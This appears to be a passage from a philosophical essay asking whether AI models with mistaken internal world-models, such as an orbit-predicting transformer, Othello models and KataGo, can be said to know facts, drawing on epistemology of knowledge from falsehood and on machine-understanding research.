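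Behaviour showed that something was wrong with both taxi models, but it took an intervention to show that the problems were different. An example shows how weak the evidence from behaviour can be. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to have a bad map or a good map on which it sometimes loses its place. A model with a bad map fails a hard detour test with probability 0.95, and one that loses its place fails with probability 0.8. After a failure, the probability of a bad map rises only from 0.5 to 0.54. Now suppose you change the model's represented position and it makes the right move from the new place. If that result has a probability of 0.05 with a bad map and 0.9 with a good one, the probability of a bad map falls to about 0.06.

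A system that keeps succeeding when conditions change can also have a wrong picture of the world. KataGo had done well in millions of games against excellent opponents, but none of them had tried to capture a ring. Changing many conditions matters less than changing the ones in which a wrong picture would affect the result. A chatbot whose picture of Japan has Okayama as a suburb of Osaka could book a thousand trains from requests worded a hundred ways without a mistake, so we would learn more by asking it how long the journey takes.

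## Whether success with a wrong picture counts as knowledge

Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia can still know that the Opera House is in Sydney. Similarly, a chatbot that represents Okayama as a suburb of Osaka might know that Koraku-en is in Okayama, since its mistake is about a different proposition. So before asking whether a system with a wrong picture of the world has knowledge, we need to say which proposition we mean.

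### Four propositions about a planet

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained to predict orbits is a good example to work through, because it did one task almost perfectly and a closely related one badly. Here are four propositions it might know:

1. The planet will be at this position tomorrow.
2. The planet's orbit is an ellipse.
3. The force on the planet falls with the square of its distance from the sun.
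4. These inputs usually precede that output.

"Tomorrow" and "this position" are both loose, because the model predicted positions a week or six months ahead and recorded them in bins about 2.1 million kilometres wide. The propositions about the ellipse and the force are true of the simulated solar systems, because Vafa and colleagues generated those systems from Newton's laws and left out the planets' pull on one another. The propositions are only approximately true of the real solar system.

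| Proposition | Explanatory test | Instrumental knowledge | Interpretationism | Tool view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planet will be at this position tomorrow | Probably yes | Yes, if one task is enough | Yes, but saying so adds little | No, but a user can learn it from the model |
| The orbit is an ellipse | Not shown | Not shown | Perhaps | No |
| The force falls with the square of distance | No | No | No | No |
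| These inputs usually precede that output | Probably not | No, this is how the instrument works | No, a belief about the planet explains more | No |

The best candidate for something the model knows is the planet's next position. Its output stands for a position, could be wrong and is nearly always right. The planet's earlier movements account for both the prediction and the future position, though the future position can't have caused the prediction. It is less obvious that the representation explains any success. For a single prediction, saying that the model succeeded because it represented the right position just repeats that the prediction was right. But the model could also generate long orbits accurately, using each predicted position as an input to the next prediction. Getting one position right then helps to explain why it gets the next one right.

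Yildirim and Paul define instrumental knowledge by a set of abilities, so their verdict depends on how wide a range of abilities is required. The model handled solar systems it had never seen, but it did only one thing with them, which makes it rather like a thermostat. If an interpretationist says the model believes a planet will be at a certain place, this predicts only that the model will output that place, which we could have said without mentioning beliefs. Attributing this belief would explain more if the model also warned of collisions or planned a spacecraft's route.

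Goddu and colleagues would reject all four propositions because the model is a tool and only agents know things. They can still allow that an astronomer learns the planet's position by using the model. On this view, nobody knows where the planet will be until she reads the output, but that is no stranger than nobody knowing the temperature until someone reads the thermometer.

It is harder to show that a model knows the orbit is an ellipse. Liu and colleagues could read each ellipse's length, width and orientation from their own models when these were given 100 past positions. But every orbit in the training data was an ellipse, so a model could use these measurements without representing the shape itself. Researchers could add comets that follow open curves, passing the sun once and never returning. If the model's activations distinguished the two shapes and the model used the difference,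 it would have a state that represents an orbit as an ellipse rather than an open curve. An interpretationist might not require this evidence if treating the model as believing that the orbits are ellipses already predicted its mistakes.

On all four views, the model did not know the law of force. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output forces, its predictions fitted a different wrong formula for each sample. So it lacked the ability that instrumental knowledge requires, and anyone who assumed it knew Newton's law would have predicted its answers incorrectly.

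A model may do better on individual forces than on the law, which describes how force changes with distance. Liu and colleagues describe their models given only two positions as knowing the force implicitly, without stating Newton's equations. To test whether a model also represents the law, researchers could double the distance it represents and see whether the force it represents falls to a quarter.

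It is more plausible that the model knows the planet's position than that it knows which outputs usually follow which inputs, though sceptics often suggest that the latter is all a predictive model could know. The model follows the pattern between inputs and outputs, but following a pattern isn't the same as representing that it holds. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in 1895. If you had to represent a rule before you could follow it, you would also have to represent a rule for applying that rule, and so on without end. A system must therefore follow some rules because of how it works, without representing them.

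Paul could say the same about instruments such as a television remote. If a single internal cause produces many of the model's predictions, the model has at most tacit knowledge of the pattern.

### Narrow success and know-how

Luck can't explain the model's accurate predictions for thousands of unfamiliar solar systems, so it isn't a good reason to deny that the model knows anything. A stronger objection is that the model fits a narrow range of cases and would fail outside it. That may be true, but it doesn't make the predictions within the range lucky. A fisherman who can predict the tides in his own harbour knows when high water will be there, even if he couldn't predict the tides in the next harbour.

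It seems more accurate to say that the model knows the predictions but not the theory. Kepler was in a similar position, since he didn't know the law of force.

The orbit model may instead have only know-how. But Piccinini and Hetherington treat knowing that something is so as a kind of know-how, so they would find it hard to separate the model's know-how from knowing where the planet will be. They call a representation implicit if the agent can't easily put it into words, which would include any representation in the orbit model, since it has no language.

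Piccinini and Hetherington also think that sentences are poorly suited to expressing what most brain states represent. A typical state can't be negated or joined to another with "or", and it represents both what is there now and how it will probably change. That description would fit a state that tracks a planet, so a model with this kind of know-how could have implicit knowledge of where the planet is going. They leave scientific theories for later work, so their account doesn't cover the law of force.

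### Being right about something narrower

Another defense of the model is that its picture is not wrong, because it correctly represents something narrower than we assumed. Vafa and colleagues found some support for this in Othello. They took models trained on lists of moves and fine-tuned them to output the board. The boards were often wrong, but a wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. In another test, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the models on a few labelled games. The models were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both.

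You could conclude that these models misrepresent the board, or that they instead represent which moves are legal, and do so correctly. KataGo can be defended in the same way. Perhaps it represented the ring of stones only as safe from the kinds of opponents it had met, which was true.

This defence makes misrepresentation very hard to establish, because one can explain away any mistake by narrowing the content until it is true. For example, we could say that someone who thinks the Earth is flat is representing only her own neighbourhood, which is fairly flat.

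The information a state carries doesn't settle what it represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing glasses that flip the image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. Her visual states carry as much information about the object as anyone's, yet she seems to misrepresent where it is. They also mention brain cells that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, all at once.

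On Shea's account, a state's content has to explain the system's success at its task. A narrower content is therefore the right one only if it explains that success as well as the broader one does.

For some of the Othello models, it doesn't. The wrong boards came from Mamba models, which carry a summary of the game forward and can't look back at the list of moves. A summary that recorded only the moves that are legal now would be useless a turn later, so for the model to keep finding legal moves, its summary must also include discs that don't yet affect which moves are legal.

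On Shea's account, by fine-tuning the orbit model, the researchers probably created the misrepresentation of force that their test seemed to discover. Before fine-tuning, explaining the model's success did not require a state that represents force, so the model probably had no false representation of force either. Fine-tuning then rewarded its outputs for matching the force on the planet. This gave the outputs the task of representing force, and most of them were wrong.

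The best evidence that a system misrepresents something comes from a state that gets its content from successes in other cases. Suppose KataGo does miscount the empty points next to a chain of stones when the chain forms a ring. The count helps it to win because it is right for thousands of ordinary chains. It is better to say that the state stands for "the number of empty points" than for "the number of empty points, or for rings, whatever the network counts", because the longer description explains none of the wins any better. The count is therefore wrong for rings.

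The chatbot with the odd picture of Japan could be a similar case. If it has a state for being a suburb of Osaka, and this state helps it give good directions to real suburbs, it makes a mistake whenever it applies the state to Okayama.

### Knowledge that comes from a falsehood

A false belief can also lead to knowledge of something else. In *Knowledge from Falsehood* (2005), Ted Warfield imagines counting 53 people at his talk and concluding that his 100 handouts are enough. In fact there are 52, because one person changed seats and he counted them twice. He still seems to know that he has enough handouts.

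Peter Klein tried to say when this happens in *Useful False Beliefs* (2008). Roughly, the false belief has to entail a truth that the person's evidence also supports, and this truth has to support the conclusion. "There are 53 people" entails that there are fewer than 60, which is true, well supported by the count, and enough to show that 100 handouts will do. (Some critics reply that Warfield's knowledge comes from this truth all along, and that the false belief plays no real part.)

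This helps to tell whether an AI system that reaches a true answer through a mistake knows that answer. The model that confused Shuraku-en with Koraku-en inferred the right prefecture from the wrong city. Its false belief entails the true conclusion, but its evidence is about the wrong garden. Correcting the confusion would leave the model no reason to choose that prefecture, so it doesn't know the answer. Warfield does know that he has enough handouts, because he would still have good reason to think so if his count were corrected.

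Newton's law of gravitation is the most important human example, because it is also false. General relativity replaced it, partly because Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts. That is about 23 kilometres per orbit, so the error would take more than 20,000 years to reach the width of one bin in the orbit model. An astronomer who uses Newton's law to predict Mercury's position next week therefore knows where it will be, to within any distance most people care about. The law entails that the force *nearly* follows an inverse square at this distance, which is true and well supported.

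Warfield and Klein would say she knows the position but doesn't know that Newton's law is exactly true, since nobody can know a falsehood. This defence doesn't extend to the orbit model's formulas, because the formula that left out distance doesn't entail anything close to the truth about how force varies with distance.

### Useful idealisations and reliable errors

Catherine Elgin goes further in *True Enough* (2017) and argues that falsehoods can be part of understanding something. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases by treating molecules as spheres that take up no space and don't attract one another. No gas is like this, but the model shows how pressure depends on temperature and volume, and for air in an ordinary room the error is tiny. Elgin calls such idealisations felicitous falsehoods. She holds that people who use them well understand the subject, but doesn't claim that they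 *know* the false statements.

An AI system could understand something in this way with a picture that is wrong in its details, as long as the picture captures something that matters for the purpose. Success at one task is weak evidence that it does. A physicist can also say roughly when the gas model will break down, for instance at very high pressure. The taxi model trained on shortest routes gave no such warning after a detour and kept making illegal turns.

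Angela Mendelovici has argued that a mental state can be wrong in the same way every time and still be useful (*Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, 2013). Some philosophers think that objects don't really have the colours they appear to have. If they are right, everyone who sees a ripe tomato misrepresents its surface, but always in the same way, so apparent colour is still a good guide to which tomatoes are ripe. On this view, you can know that the tomato is ripe even though you can't know it has the colour it appears to have.

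Mendelovici uses such cases against theories on which a state represents whatever it reliably tracks, because those theories rule out this kind of error. Shea's account partly shares this problem, because if a state is never correct, its correctness can't explain any success. The KataGo and suburb examples partly avoid it, because in each case the state is correct elsewhere. But if a simple system had one state that was always wrong, an explanatory account would probably assign the state a different content, under which it would be correct.

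### Two accounts of machine understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding in language models. A model has conceptual understanding if a single internal state unites many descriptions of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It understands the state of the world if it connects these internal states to represent facts, or tracks a changing situation such as the position on an Othello board. It has principled understanding if it replaces many memorised facts with the rule behind them.

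Their clearest example of a principle comes from a small model that learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. It first memorised examples, then came to treat each number as a rotation around a circle, and added two numbers by making one rotation after the other. It could then do sums it had never seen.

A child who has memorised that 7 × 8 = 56 knows it. Likewise, if the model represented and used the answers it had memorised before this change, it may have known each of those sums without understanding why they were true. The orbit model seems similar, since it tracks the planet but lacks the principle.

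Beckmann and Queloz also found that having a good mechanism doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it. Othello-GPT seems to use its board less in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb are enough by then. Other models have a mechanism that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but the plausibility of the content can override it. They are less likely to accept a valid argument with strange premises than one about apples being fruit. So a model could know something in one situation and fail to use it in another, and its overall score would not show which had happened.

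David Freeborn proposes a more general standard in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. In his account, a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model of that thing, the model tracks the property without merely memorising it, stable links connect the model to the thing, and the system can use the model to derive roughly correct claims. The model may idealise or even misrepresent other features, as long as it is good enough for its purpose. This standard is weaker than requiring a right picture of the world, and is close to Elgin's.

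To separate understanding from memorising, Freeborn uses compression. A hypothesis H captures a real pattern in data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L is the length of the shortest description in bits, and L(D | H) is what remains to be described once you have H. For example, a list of 500 positions from one orbit, at about 26 bits each, takes roughly 13,000 bits. Suppose instead that you use 1,000 bits to state Kepler's rules, 160 to specify this particular ellipse, and 2 bits per position to correct small errors. The total is 2,160 bits, about a sixth as many. Compression isn't sufficient, because a system can also save space with a shortcut, such as recognising animals by the background of the photograph.

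Understanding then comes in degrees. Freeborn thinks Tycho Brahe, who could predict the planets' positions by interpolating between his observations, understood a little about their orbits. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravity each brought a deeper understanding, as did Gauss's explanation of that law by a field spreading evenly in three dimensions.

Freeborn also trained two networks on some of Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky. The other had Kepler's ellipse built in and only had to learn the details. This second network found an eccentricity (a measure of how stretched the ellipse is) of about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn thinks it is debatable how much credit the network deserves. On the explanatory test, it makes sense to divide the credit, because the network got its figure for the eccentricity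 from Brahe's data but was given the ellipse by a programmer, who got it from Kepler.

Freeborn concludes that neural networks often have real but fractured understanding. They piece together patterns that each work locally, and evidence for one pattern may not support the others. The orbit model's formulas fit this description well.

### Whether people meet the standard

If the explanatory account denies knowledge to systems that rely on a patchwork of shortcuts, it may also deny knowledge to people. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube. Many drew a curve, although the ball goes straight. People who make this mistake still catch balls and drive round corners. Freeborn similarly argues that a physicist catches a ball without solving any equations and would probably miss it on the moon.

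The objection fails because the test applies to one proposition at a time and doesn't require a correct theory. A student who draws the wrong path for a ball leaving a curved tube doesn't know how such balls move, but she can know that a ball is coming towards her. She represents this, the ball accounts for the representation, and using the representation helps her catch the ball. Similarly, we shouldn't deny that the orbit model knows the planet's position just because it lacks the law of force.

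Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also rely on shortcuts. But they think people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many things, whereas the checks that researchers have found inside models are scattered and isolated. They conclude that we can't trust models as we trust people who think in this way. This is a good reason to be careful about relying on a model in unfamiliar situations, but a weaker reason to deny that the model knows a particular fact, since a four-year-old knows where the biscuits are without looking for general principles.

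A defender of the explanatory account can add that explanation comes in degrees. Suppose a chatbot books the right train for 95% of requests, but for only 60% after researchers disable its representation of where places are. If guessing would succeed 10% of the time, the representation accounts for 35 of the 85 percentage points above guessing, or about 41%. In another chatbot, it might account for 90% of the success above guessing.

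It doesn't follow that the second chatbot knows *more strongly* that Koraku-en is in Okayama. Most philosophers think that a person either knows that something is so or doesn't, even though they can understand it more or less well. The degrees could instead work like degrees of justification, so that a system knows something once its representation explains enough of its success. The threshold would be partly a matter of choice, and we might reasonably demand more of a system that prescribes drugs than of one that books trains.

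The percentages would also be harder to interpret if a model had several mechanisms for the same task. Beckmann and Queloz describe two mechanisms by which Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One responds to words like "plays" and makes every sport more likely, while the other responds to the name and favours basketball. If researchers disabled the second mechanism and a third took over, the success rate would hardly fall, and they might wrongly conclude that the model had never used the second. To avoid this mistake, they would have to disable the mechanisms together as well as one at a time.
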